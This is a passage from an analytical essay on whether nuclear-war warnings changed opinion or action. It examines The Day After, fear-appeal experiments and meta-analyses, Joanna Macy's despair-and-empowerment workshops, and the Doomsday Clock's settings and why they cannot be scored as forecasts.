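The film also gave viewers nothing to do. Its closing written message expressed hope that the world's peoples and leaders would find a way to avert such a war, but did not suggest one. Gergen's complaint about this resembled the advice that Sandman and Valenti later gave activists. One antinuclear group had licensed the number 800-NUCLEAR and planned to advertise it during the film, but ABC refused to run the advertisement during the broadcast or in the 48 hours after it. The absence of a suggested remedy may be the best explanation for the lack of action, but testing this would take a randomized experiment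 comparing the film with a version that offered one.

### Hiroshima-Nagasaki and *Amerika*

Donald Granberg and Norman Faye's 1972 study helps to separate the effect of a film from the effect of a national controversy. The two Missouri sociologists showed students the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki* in 1970. According to Fiske, the film made the students more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but had no effect on their preferences about nuclear policy.

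Boyer describes the same students as more opposed to nuclear war after the film. The two accounts are compatible if the students became more opposed to nuclear war without changing their views on what the government should do about its weapons. The results closely resemble those for *The Day After*, although these students had not been through weeks of argument about the film beforehand. A film about nuclear war can therefore probably upset people and make them more pessimistic without such publicity, even if publicity explains much of the rise in attention in 1983.

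In February 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. The political scientist William Adams, who had worked with Crossen on the 1983 surveys, questioned people before and after it. According to EPPC (1987), 49 percent of his sample thought beforehand that the United Nations was doing a good job, and 50 percent thought so afterwards.

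### Did the broadcast change history?

Later accounts often credit the film with much more influence than the surveys found. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) gives it "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". Media Education Foundation's *New doc offers a riveting behind-the-scenes look* promotes a documentary about the TV movie "that changed the world". David Craig's 2023 book on the film is subtitled *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War*.

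The studies contradict the claim about public opinion, at least for opinion about policy. Craig also seems to exaggerate how frightened people were at the time. In GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023), he recalls that practically everyone expected a world war at any moment and understood this almost fatalistically. But in a Gallup poll taken as the film came out, which The Bulwark cites, 40 percent of Americans thought a nuclear war likely within ten years.

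The case for the film's influence on history therefore depends mostly on one viewer, President Reagan, who had watched it privately that October and found it depressing. Opinion polls cannot show whether it changed his thinking. Meyer says it did. Webb (2019), in *'The Day After'*, reports that Reagan sent Meyer a telegram in 1987 crediting the film with a part in the INF Treaty, but Webb cites no document. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and the administration went ahead with the missiles for Europe.

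In *Apocalypse Television*, a favorable review of Craig's book, Intondi (2024) argues more carefully that the film, the freeze campaign and the huge New York march of 1982 together influenced Reagan. This is plausible, but it gives no way to tell how much the film contributed. Intondi also cites the fact that "we are all alive right now" as evidence of the film's success, but that would also be true if the film had made no difference.

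### *A House of Dynamite*

Campaigners had similar hopes for Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, which began streaming on Netflix on October 24, 2025. It follows American officials in the minutes after an unidentified attacker launches a single nuclear missile at Chicago. The film had 22.1 million views in its first three days, according to TheWrap's *Kathryn Bigelow's 'A House of Dynamite' Explodes With 22.1 Million Views*. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours watched by the film's length, so this figure, like the 1983 ratings, is not a count of people.

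The film stops before the missile lands, whereas *The Day After* spent much of its time on the aftermath. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that young viewers already know how destructive the weapons are, and that a streaming film can reach those who don't follow the news. As in 1983, campaigners organized around the film. Ploughshares' *Netflix and Not-So-Chill* lists watch parties, a kit for hosting them, and discussions with experts. At least one party led into a discussion of campaigning for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, so those attending had a specific demand to consider.

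There is little evidence of the film's effect. The Arms Control Association's *Film Perspective* says some survey data suggest the film could lead more people to demand action. Just Security found signs in Google search data that viewers looked into American nuclear policy during the film's first week on Netflix. The searches soon declined, much as attention to nuclear war had faded within weeks of *The Day After*.

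## Experiments with frightening and encouraging messages

McClenney and Neiss (1989) found that people who felt some control over political events were more likely to choose to watch *The Day After*. They found no effect of the film itself on how people responded to the nuclear threat. They then ran an experiment in which they assigned each participant a message.

### Fear, encouragement and plain information

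One message in the experiment was meant to frighten people about nuclear arms, another to persuade them that they could do something about arms control, and a third only gave information. McClenney and Neiss then measured what people remembered, what they intended to do and whether they acted. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act.

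McClenney and Neiss attributed the difference to the way men learn to deal with fear, which they called the "macho" response, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The reported differences all involve the frightening message, so they provide no evidence that the encouraging message led to more action than plain information did.

Summaries of the study give the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of participants. Both matter because the result is an interaction, meaning that the message's effect depends on the person's sex, and interactions are hard to measure. Suppose 120 people took part, 20 men and 20 women for each message, and about half of them acted. If the researchers compared everyone who got the frightening message with everyone who got the information, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 22 percentage points in the share who acted.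 To find the interaction, they would have to compare the gap among men with the gap among women, and chance could make those gaps differ by up to 44 points. They would need four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely as the simple comparison.

According to *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, the Connecticut dissertation that describes the same three studies, the researchers also combined the messages with measures of denial, sense of control, responsibility, beliefs about survival and spiritual outlook. With so many possible combinations, one striking result may well appear by chance. The finding is a reason to analyze men and women separately in future experiments, but it can't support advice to frighten women and reassure men.

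Repeating the experiment would be the best check, but few experiments in this field have been repeated. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened more than 18,000 search results and found 256 suitable articles published since the Cold War. They saw only limited progress from scattered, one-off studies toward a coordinated field.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

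There is far more research on fear appeals in general. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate samples, totaling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one, a neutral one or no message. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, so a typical person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

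Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for messages, recommended behaviors and audiences for which fear appeals backfired, and found none. This counts against Sandman and Valenti's prediction that more fear would only deepen people's numbness. But an average can hide a minority who react badly, and some individual experiments did find strong negative effects. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a check on whether the message had frightened anyone.

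Making a moderately frightening message more frightening doesn't seem to help, either. In the 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message worked about as well as the moderate one (a difference of −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.29). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite newer research that tracks the same person at different levels of fear. It suggests that persuasion rises with fear and then falls, a pattern that comparisons between groups can miss.

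The pooled data partly support McClenney and Neiss's result. Fear appeals worked better in samples with more women, with the effect size rising by about 0.03 for every extra 10 percent. If that trend held from all-male to all-female audiences, the effect would be roughly 0.1 for men and 0.4 for women. Men would then respond weakly, but they would not be put off. Even this difference may come from the topics, since many of the all-female samples received messages about women's health.

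### Adding a remedy

Messages that told people they could carry out the recommended action, or that it would work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that said neither. In one antismoking experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, a threatening message had no effect on smokers' intentions to quit when it came with little encouragement (−0.01), but a large effect when it came with a lot (0.81). Other experiments did not find this pattern. In one on exercise, with only 40 women in each comparison, the frightening message had its largest effect when it offered no encouragement.

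Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about fear. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behavior, and just six qualified. In these, a threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high.

These results may be less contradictory than they look. People who hear a message that omits the remedy won't necessarily feel helpless, because they can fall back on what they already believe. Most smokers know that quitting would protect them, but most Americans doubted that they could do anything to prevent a nuclear war. A lecture that left out the remedy would have left them with that doubt. The effect on such an audience is therefore probably smaller than the average of 0.21.

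Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two kinds of encouragement, which earlier reviews had often combined. They analyzed 158 comparisons, most of which Tannenbaum and colleagues had already used, and looked only at intentions and behavior. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action worked, compared with 0.18 when they didn't address whether it worked. The effect was about the same whether or not people were told that they were capable of the action (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). But only one of the 84 manuscripts described an experiment that varied this second kind of encouragement by itself, so it may deserve further testing.

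In some experiments, researchers told people that the remedy was unreliable or hard to carry out. Under Witte's theory, people who feel helpless turn to controlling their fear, so these messages should have backfired. On average they did not, but there were few such experiments, and the effect of calling the action difficult was close to zero.

### Attitudes, intentions and behavior

A campaign can change what people think without changing what they do, so it matters which one an experiment measured. Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed the three outcomes separately for messages that stressed how bad the harm would be, how likely it was to affect the listener, or both. The table gives the range in which each average effect probably lies. If a range includes zero, there may have been no effect.

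| What the message stressed | Attitudes | Intentions | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm would be | 0.06 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.42 |
| How likely it was to strike the listener | −0.51 to 1.47 | 0.15 to 0.59 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
| Both | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.63 |

Messages about the severity of harm alone reliably changed attitudes and intentions but not behavior. Caldicott's "bombing run" was mostly about severity. Adding the likelihood of harm may help, which would fit Diamond and Bachman's advice to stress how soon a war might come. But the ranges for the two kinds of message overlap on behavior, so the apparent advantage of including likelihood could be due to chance.

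Many of these experiments also relied on people's own reports of their behavior. When researchers check behavior themselves, they may find no effect. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behavior. That study compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and people who saw the frightening version were no more likely to get vaccinated.

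McClenney and Neiss went further than most by measuring action on a political issue. Over the short period of their experiment, people who said they intended to act were more likely to do so, and people who showed less denial also acted more.

### Taking a pill and joining a movement

About four-fifths of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's data were about health. For example, Chu (1966), *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, gave 1,204 schoolchildren different versions of a talk on the dangers of roundworms and then counted how many wanted to take a drug against them. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated that the effect of a frightening talk was 0.36 when the children heard that the drug worked poorly, 0.52 when they heard that it worked moderately well and 1.71 when they heard that it worked very well. The children also tended to play down the danger when they were told that the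 drug worked poorly.

The drug, like sunscreen, protects the person who uses it regardless of what other people do. A signer who expects an arms control petition to help has to believe that an agreement would make war less likely, that public pressure could bring one about, that enough other people will join in, and that one more signature matters. Evidence that a remedy works is the most useful addition to a frightening message, but it is also the hardest thing for a political campaign to supply honestly. A doctor can cite trials of a drug, but disarmament campaigners had no comparable evidence for any of these four beliefs.

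The incentives also differ, because a treaty that makes war less likely protects the people who stayed at home as much as those who marched. A movement usually needs people to keep coming back, whereas a vaccination is over in minutes. Fear appeals for one-time actions had about twice the effect of those for repeated ones (0.43 against 0.21), so they may work better for collecting signatures than for keeping volunteers.

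Experiments on shared dangers are scarce, and their results are mixed. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 across 13 samples on the environment or society, not far below the overall figure. Bigsby and Albarracín, who excluded attitudes from their outcomes, found an effect of only 0.06 across 11 comparisons on similar topics. The difference could mean that fear changes opinions about shared dangers but rarely leads to action, though both groups of studies are small and they differ in other ways.

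Tannenbaum and colleagues' data also include a 1965 experiment on men that appears to be the fallout-shelter study Sandman and Valenti cited. A stronger threat to the listener's family made the message more persuasive (0.84), while a stronger threat to the nation made almost no difference (0.01). A stronger threat to the listener himself made it less persuasive (−0.52), which resembles the reaction of McClenney and Neiss's men. Each comparison had only 24 to 28 men, and only the family result can be distinguished from chance, by a narrow margin.

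A health experiment could also underestimate what fear does for a movement, because it usually measures individual responses, while someone alarmed by a lecture may bring friends to the next meeting. Roser and Thompson (1995), in *Fear Appeals and the Formation of Active Publics*, came closer to studying this. They showed a film about environmental contamination to 102 students who had not been involved in the issue, and examined how such a film might turn an indifferent audience into an active one. The students' thoughts and emotions while watching were related to how they preferred to cope with the threat. These preferences don't show whether the students would campaign, and the experiment couldn't follow what happens when frightened people start recruiting one another.

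### Recent experiments on nuclear war

Recent experiments on nuclear weapons have mostly measured public support for using them. A summary by the War Prevention Initiative describes two American survey experiments in which vivid information about what the weapons would do to a city reduced support for a nuclear strike. An explicit warning that the enemy might retaliate also reduced support. People were more willing to support an attack when the decision was the president's rather than their own.

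The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023) found that few people knew much about nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. In a 2023 experiment, researchers at Cambridge showed infographics on the subject to 750 people in the United States and 750 in Britain, while the same number in each country saw none. Everyone then read invented news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said whether the West should respond in kind.

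Support for retaliation was 16 percent lower in the American group that saw the infographics and 13 percent lower in the British one, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These must be proportional reductions, because few people supported retaliation in the first place. According to University of Cambridge figures, 20.7 percent of American men and 14.1 percent of American women supported it, compared with 24.4 and 16.1 percent in Britain. A 16 percent reduction from those levels is only about three percentage points. With 750 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of nearly four points, so neither country's result is convincing by itself, though it helps that support was lower in both.

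The researchers reported larger reductions among supporters of the governing parties, 36 percent for American Democrats and 33 percent for British Conservatives. Because these groups are smaller, the figures call for the same caution as McClenney and Neiss's difference between men and women. The infographics also covered deaths from the explosions themselves, so nuclear winter may not have been what changed people's minds.

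Even a solid result would not show whether the information could mobilize anyone. Most of the people who saw no infographics already declined to support retaliation, and they could hold that opinion without signing a petition or going to a meeting.

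## Despair and empowerment workshops

From the late 1970s, Joanna Macy, an American activist and scholar of Buddhism, brought people together for hours or days to tell one another how they felt about the possible end of the world. She believed they would leave more able to do something about it. In most of the experiments, by contrast, people took in a message and then answered questions about it on their own.

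### How the workshops began

In the spring of 1977 Macy was on a train crossing the Charles River in Boston, on her way home from an all-day symposium on threats to human survival. She already knew most of what she had heard, but a film about baby seals had broken through her defenses, and she wept in front of the other passengers. In a 1983 interview, *Joanna Macy interviewed by John Rowan*, she recalled asking herself for weeks afterwards, "do I go crazy with that knowledge, or do I numb myself?" At first she kept quiet to avoid burdening the people she loved. When she raised the subject, colleagues tried to cheer her up, which she found intolerable.

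More than a year later Macy chaired a week-long seminar on planetary survival at the University of Notre Dame. The academics had brought papers, but she asked them to begin by introducing themselves and describing how the global crisis had entered their minds in the past year. The group became unusually close, meeting morning, noon and night and laughing a good deal. Late one evening they came up with the name "despair work", after the "grief work" that bereaved people do to accept a death. Despair work was meant only to release people's feelings about the loss of the world, not to make them accept it.

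Macy wrote an article on the idea and left for South Asia. When she returned fourteen months later, people were passing around photocopies of photocopies of the article and asking her how to put the idea into practice. She began to run workshops, and so did others, including psychotherapists, who formed a loose network called Interhelp. *From Despair to Empowerment*, a history by Interhelp's successor, Work That Reconnects, names the psychologist Chellis Glendinning and the activist Fran Peavey as co-developers of the method. Macy's handbook for facilitators, *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age*, came out in 1983 with about 47 exercises, and by then the workshops were spreading to Europe, Australia and Japan.

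### The theory

Macy soon came to think "despair" was the wrong word because it implies that a person has lost hope. She preferred "pain for the world", a mixture of fear, anger, sorrow and guilt that can exist alongside hope. The distinction matters when comparing her work with the surveys of high school seniors, because Diamond and Bachman used "despair" for the expectation that humanity would not survive. The feelings Macy wanted people to express were often closer to what Diamond and Bachman called "concern".

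Macy's theory starts from the claim that this pain is healthy. Chris Johnstone has led these workshops for more than thirty years and wrote a book with Macy. In *Gaian psychology in practice*, Johnstone (2019) compares the pain to grief after a death in the family, which nobody treats as an illness. In their view, people feel pain for the world because they belong to it and care about it.

The next claim is that people suppress the pain and that doing so harms them. They may fear that it will overwhelm them or that others will think them morbid, or, like Macy, they may want to protect their families. Macy thought suppression drained people's energy and kept them from using what they knew. In *Transcending Despair*, an essay in a social work journal, Goroff (1988) similarly argued that repressed fear of nuclear disaster makes people feel powerless, so they do nothing. Fuld and Nevin described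 the opposite order, in which people feel powerless first and then stop noticing the threat. If Macy and Goroff are right, talking about the fear should make people feel more powerful even when nobody has offered them a plan.

Johnstone cites a 1986 study by James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall to support the case for talking. The study found health benefits when people confronted traumatic events they had lived through. It supports the theory only indirectly, because it did not test whether talking about a future nuclear war leads to political action.

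Macy's last claim is that people have to do this together. Someone who says aloud that she is afraid for the world discovers that others are too, and stops thinking of herself as odd. Macy had studied systems theory, which deals with how parts form wholes, and she thought people would also come to see themselves as parts of something larger that could act through them. A good team can do things its members could not do separately, but the further idea that the living Earth feels pain through human beings is closer to a religious conviction and could not be tested with a questionnaire.

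### A workshop, stage by stage

Facilitators today arrange the exercises in four stages that they call the Spiral. In the Mind & Life Podcast's *Systems Change* (2026), the Indian facilitator Shayontoni Ghosh takes listeners through a session, which can last two hours or a weekend. Participants first agree to keep what they hear confidential and settle how they will treat one another. In the early 1980s, participants also introduced themselves in the same way the professors at Notre Dame had.

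The first stage is gratitude. In pairs or in a circle, people say what they are thankful for or what motivates them. This is supposed to steady them before they turn to anything painful.

In the second stage, "honoring our pain for the world", partners take turns completing sentences aloud. One of Johnstone's begins, "When I consider the condition of our world, I think things are getting...", and in another they name the feelings that come up. In the Truth Mandala, a later exercise, people step into a circle one at a time, pick up an object that stands for fear, anger, sorrow or emptiness, and speak. Many cry. The exercises are meant to let people say these things without anyone interrupting, arguing or trying to cheer them up.

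In this stage, unlike in Helen Caldicott's lectures, the participants supply the content. In guidelines from 1981 quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Peavey told discussion leaders not to follow a frightening film with "further horrifying facts", and called doing so "a violent act".

The third stage, "seeing with new eyes", uses imagination to change how people understand the pain they have just described. They might picture the world as a hawk sees it. In the Council of All Beings, which Macy and John Seed devised in 1985 for Australian rainforest activists, each person speaks for another form of life. Facilitators hope people will then see their distress as a sign of connection and feel less alone with the problem.

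In the last stage, "going forth", each person chooses something to do, however small, at home, at work or in the community, and tells the group. The facilitator does not hand out a petition or set a common demand. Workshops in the 1980s also taught breathing exercises to help people keep up with the news, because many told Macy they had stopped reading newspapers.

### From the bomb to the climate

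According to the Work That Reconnects history, many thousands of people from inside and outside the peace, justice and environmental movements took part in the workshops in the early 1980s. Johnstone puts the total since then in the hundreds of thousands. Both figures are estimates, because anyone may lead a workshop and nobody keeps a register.

The method survived the end of the Cold War because its subject changed. In 1998 Macy and Molly Young Brown published *Coming Back to Life*, a manual with more than sixty practices, and the method became known as the Work That Reconnects. Macy and Johnstone wrote *Active Hope* (2012) for people who might never attend a workshop. Climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion have since adopted the method, and a university pilot in Swansea, described in *No one talks about it*, used it to get people talking about their climate fears. *A Scoping Review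 of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* names it as one of the two group models that practitioners most appreciated, though only two of the reviewed papers mentioned it.

### What participants reported

In 1983 Macy told Rowan that most participants felt better able to deal with the problems that had caused them pain. Some could read the newspaper again, some started organizations or gave time to peace work, and others said they now listened more and argued less with people who disagreed. These accounts describe possible effects of the workshops but don't establish how common they were.

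Johnstone had similar doubts about his own workshops. A year after each residential workshop he held between December 1992 and November 1993, he wrote to everyone who had attended. Of the 40 people, 31 replied. More than 90 percent of respondents said the workshop had strengthened their feeling that they could make a difference to the state of the world, and over half said it had done so "quite a lot" or "very deeply". About a quarter said it had changed their lives very deeply.

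The high response rate limits how much the missing replies could skew the result. Even if all nine people who didn't answer had gained nothing, about 70 percent of the 40 would still have felt at least slightly more able to make a difference. The study's design is a bigger problem, because Johnstone had no measurements from before the workshops and no comparison group, and he was surveying people he had led through an intense experience. The scale for this question ran from "not at all" to "very deeply", so nobody could report feeling less able to make a difference. He also asked how people felt but not what they had done in the year since the workshops.

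He also asked about harm, and six of the 31 reported some. Only three rated it above "slightly", and all six reported at least as much personal healing. The woman who called the workshop very deeply harmful had left early, after it brought up private grief, and later went into therapy. Nobody mentioned being traumatized by their feelings about the world. This is mildly reassuring, but rare bad reactions could easily be absent from a group this small.

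Johnstone has since surveyed people who took an online course based on *Active Hope*. Over 90 percent of more than 400 respondents said the course had significantly strengthened both their motivation and their belief that they could make a difference. But the respondents had all finished the course, and they were roughly one in thirty of the more than 12,000 people who have taken part.

In *Effects of a Novel Psychosocial Climate Resilience Course on Climate Distress, Self-Efficacy* (2025), a University of California team describes a related course and reports measurements taken before and after it. About 190 students on eight campuses took the ten-week elective on coping with climate change. Each class combined meditation, discussion of interviews with experts, short exercises and work on a group climate project. In one exercise, which came from Macy, students wrote a letter to the planet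 expressing sorrow and listing what they would do.

The students became less distressed about the climate and reported doing more to raise awareness. They also became more confident that they could cope with their emotions and work with others on a local problem. But their belief that collective action can influence government policy did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Finkel found nearly the reverse for voting and campaigning, which mainly strengthened people's belief that the political system would respond.

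Most of the gains lasted five months, although only about 71 students were still answering by then. The researchers did not compare them with students who had not taken the course, and Macy's letter was a small part of it, so the result is little evidence about her method. Limited evaluation is common in this field. *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change* examined 24 programs that organizations offer to people distressed about the climate, and none reported a formal method of evaluation.

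### Objections and replies

Sandman and Valenti shared Macy's belief that people had repressed their fear, and they thought her approach much better than frightening people. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they objected on practical grounds that most people who came to Interhelp workshops were already at least slightly active against nuclear weapons, and that the movement could not put the rest of society through half-day sessions, let alone support everyone afterwards. Reaching one American adult in a hundred, at thirty people a session, would have taken more than 50,000 workshops.

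The workshops could also have helped the movement without recruiting anyone, if they kept existing activists from giving up. Wild Ideas quotes a letter from Macy's 1983 handbook in which an English professor from Michigan, an activist on and off for fourteen years, remarked on how many others had dropped out. Nobody seems to have checked whether participants stayed active longer than activists who didn't attend.

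The workshops might also replace political action, since someone who has wept over the arms race in sympathetic company may go home relieved and do nothing more. Johnstone's own theory makes this a serious worry, because he describes distress as an alarm that moves people to respond, and a workshop that eases the distress might also weaken the urge to act. Macy replied that the work went beyond catharsis because it changed people's idea of who they were. The Californian results somewhat support her, since the students became less distressed and more active at the same time, but their course also required them to plan a project.

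Macy and her critics both complained that people were treating a political problem as a personal one. Macy had met people who assumed that anyone so upset about the world must really be unhappy in her marriage. She answered that people felt this fear and sorrow on behalf of others. She also disliked descriptions of the workshops as a way of dealing with feelings, because people had repressed their knowledge of the danger too. Johnstone's replies suggest that the two kinds of distress are hard to separate in practice, since several people found private grief coming up alongside their grief for the world.

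The emphasis on inner change also lets a workshop avoid politics altogether. Ghosh told the Mind & Life Podcast that where the police arrest critics of the government, facilitators have to advertise in the most unassuming terms and avoid dissent. She also acknowledged the complaint that the work is "just for rich white people". An independent study group, the Anti-Oppression Resource Group, has prompted revisions to many of the exercises, but these revisions do not show whether the mix of people attending has changed.

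### Expression, company and a task

A workshop gives people a chance to express their feelings, the company of others who share them, and something to do afterwards. In Macy's theory, the first two matter most. Johnstone's respondents valued both. One was grateful for "permission to feel, to grieve, to hate, to rage, to cry", and others were grateful to learn that they were not alone. They rated the workshops more highly for personal healing than for making them feel able to change the world.

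Phoebe Tickell, a student of Macy's, ran many of the workshops but found that their focus on despair did not have the effect she wanted inside councils and companies. Her version spends less time on grief and more on imagining alternatives, taking the viewpoint of other species and trying things out. Policymakers in Britain have used one of her exercises, derived from the Council of All Beings, to help make decisions. This suggests that people can get some use out of the method without spending much time on grief, at least at work.

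The evidence on whether connection with other people helps activists is mixed. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* followed young people for a year and found that collective action was associated with greater wellbeing. In an analysis of 96 of them, feeling connected to other people accounted for only about 13 percent of that association. Collective action was also associated with less distress overall, but the indirect effect through connectedness was in the opposite direction, toward more distress. Perhaps friends who care about the climate also remind one another how bad things are.

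Separating the effects of the three ingredients would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to different kinds of meeting. Some groups could talk about their feelings while others discussed only missile policy for the same length of time. Half the groups of each kind could then finish by planning something to do. Other participants could write about their fears by themselves. Researchers would then count what everyone did over the following year. If Macy was right, the people who had shared their feelings would do more than those who had discussed missiles, even without a plan.

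## The Doomsday Clock and what its settings did

Macy's workshops reached one roomful of people at a time, while the Doomsday Clock's warning reached anyone who saw a magazine cover or, later, a news report. The warning came without a meeting to attend and often without a clear request.

### From a cover design to an annual announcement

In 1947, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was turning from a newsletter into a magazine, its co-founder Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf for a cover. Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, drew the last part of a clock face with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. She chose the time because "it suited my eye," according to the *Bulletin*'s *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Every later setting therefore adjusts a starting point that was not based on the risk of war.

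Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor, first moved the hands in 1949, to three minutes, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He made every change until his death in 1973, relying on conversations with scientists and other experts in many countries. The magazine's board of directors then took over. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025), Kennette Benedict, who became executive director in 2005, says that a 2008 reorganization gave the decision to a separate board of experts. A *Bulletin* question-and-answer page reprinted by Transcend dates this board's role to 1973, which seems to be a simplification. The board, now called the Science and Security Board, sets the Clock once a year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* also lists speaking to the press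 among the members' duties, so the people who judge the danger also publicize their judgment.

By the early 1980s the Clock was familiar enough for the Who to sing about "four minutes to midnight", but the *Bulletin* did not hold a press conference about a move until 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Benedict organized a much bigger one in January 2007, with audiences in London and Washington, and CNN broadcast it live. The board had just considered climate change and new technologies, such as those in the life sciences, for the first time.

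The *Bulletin* has moved the hands 27 times, 19 of them toward midnight. The table gives the main settings and the magazine's reasons.

| Year | Time to midnight | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None; Langsdorf liked how it looked |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | Superpowers avoid direct confrontation; scientists cooperate |
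| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | 7 minutes | Wars in Asia and the Middle East; French and Chinese bombs |
| 1980 | 7 minutes, from 9 | Stalled arms talks; "irrationality" in the conduct of states |
| 1981 | 4 minutes | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan; harder American nuclear policy |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Superpowers almost stop talking; plans for missile defense in space |
| 1988 | 6 minutes | INF Treaty |
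| 1991 | 17 minutes | Deep cuts in arsenals; most missiles and bombers off high alert |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Leaders reject arms control; climate change; disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and "failure of leadership" |

The board announced the latest setting on January 27, 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* described artificial intelligence mostly as something that could make other dangers worse. People might use AI to design pathogens that humans have no defense against, and to flood public debate with false information. The American, Russian and Chinese militaries were adopting it, and the Trump administration had revoked an executive order on AI safety. The Bulletin's longer companion text, *Disruptive technologies*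 (2026), adds that officers who rely too heavily on opaque systems in nuclear command could run a serious risk of error even if a human makes the final decision. Neither text discusses AI systems escaping human control.

The setting has not changed since. The web page for the November 2026 issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still shows 85 seconds to midnight, and the board usually announces its decision in January.

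### Why the Clock is not a forecast

A forecaster might say there is a 20 percent chance that some country will use a nuclear weapon in war before the end of 2027. She has named an event and a deadline, so other people can score her forecast. One common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her penalty would be 0.04 if nobody used a weapon and 0.64 if somebody did. A colleague who had said 1 percent would get almost zero in the first case and 0.98 in the second. One result proves little, but after a few hundred such forecasts the better forecaster should have the lower average penalty.

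Nobody can score the Clock this way, because it has no deadline and the meaning of "midnight" has changed. Midnight originally meant nuclear war, and since 2007 it has also covered ruin by climate change or biology. In 1949 the *Bulletin* told Americans that it was not predicting atomic bombs within a month or a year, though they had reason to be "deeply alarmed". In 1953 it said that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" remained before atomic explosions struck midnight for Western civilization. That was wrong if a swing meant a year, but the *Bulletin* never said how long a swing was.

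The Doomsday Clock's minutes don't convert into odds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* calls the Clock a metaphor and a reminder of perils. The board endorses neither of two possible ways to calculate danger from the setting. If halving the time doubled the danger, 2026 would be twelve times as dangerous as 1991. If the danger were the share of the hour already gone, it would have been 72 percent in 1991 and 98 percent in 2026.

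### October 1962

On October 24, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the chemist Harrison Brown began a guest editorial for the *Bulletin* on a flight to Washington. Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that, for all he knew, the editorial might never appear, and that "Midnight is upon us". The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight, and Rabinowitch left it there until he moved it back to twelve a year later. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that the hands were farther from midnight during the crisis than in the much calmer year of 2007.

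The *Bulletin* has a partial excuse for not moving the Clock during the Cuban Missile Crisis. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) points out that the worst of the crisis lasted thirteen days, too short a time for the editors to reset the Clock. They also could not have known that Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, had argued against firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine near Cuba.

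Rabinowitch's more ambitious defense was that the Clock should ignore the ups and downs of international politics and reflect "basic changes in the level of continuous danger". Seven minutes could then be correct both before and during the crisis, because the conditions that made such a crisis possible had existed all along. The move to twelve minutes also makes sense on this view, since Washington and Moscow had by then agreed on a hotline and a test ban.

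But in 1960 Rabinowitch had moved the hands back from two minutes to seven, largely because the superpowers seemed to be avoiding direct confrontation. Two years later they had the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War, so the 1960 setting looks too hopeful even by his own standard. Later boards have been more willing to respond to single events. The board moved the hands in January 2023 mainly because of the war in Ukraine, although Russia had invaded eleven months earlier.

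### If the disaster does not come

No nuclear war has followed any of these settings. The warnings may have been mistaken, the world may have been lucky, or people may have heeded the warnings and made war less likely.

The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence against the warnings than it seems. Suppose the chance of nuclear war had been the same every year from 1947 to 2026. At 5 percent a year, the world would have had less than a 2 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 79 years. At 1 percent a year, it would have had about a 45 percent chance, and at 0.1 percent, about a 92 percent chance. The absence of nuclear war therefore counts heavily against an estimate of 5 percent a year, but it hardly settles whether the risk was 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

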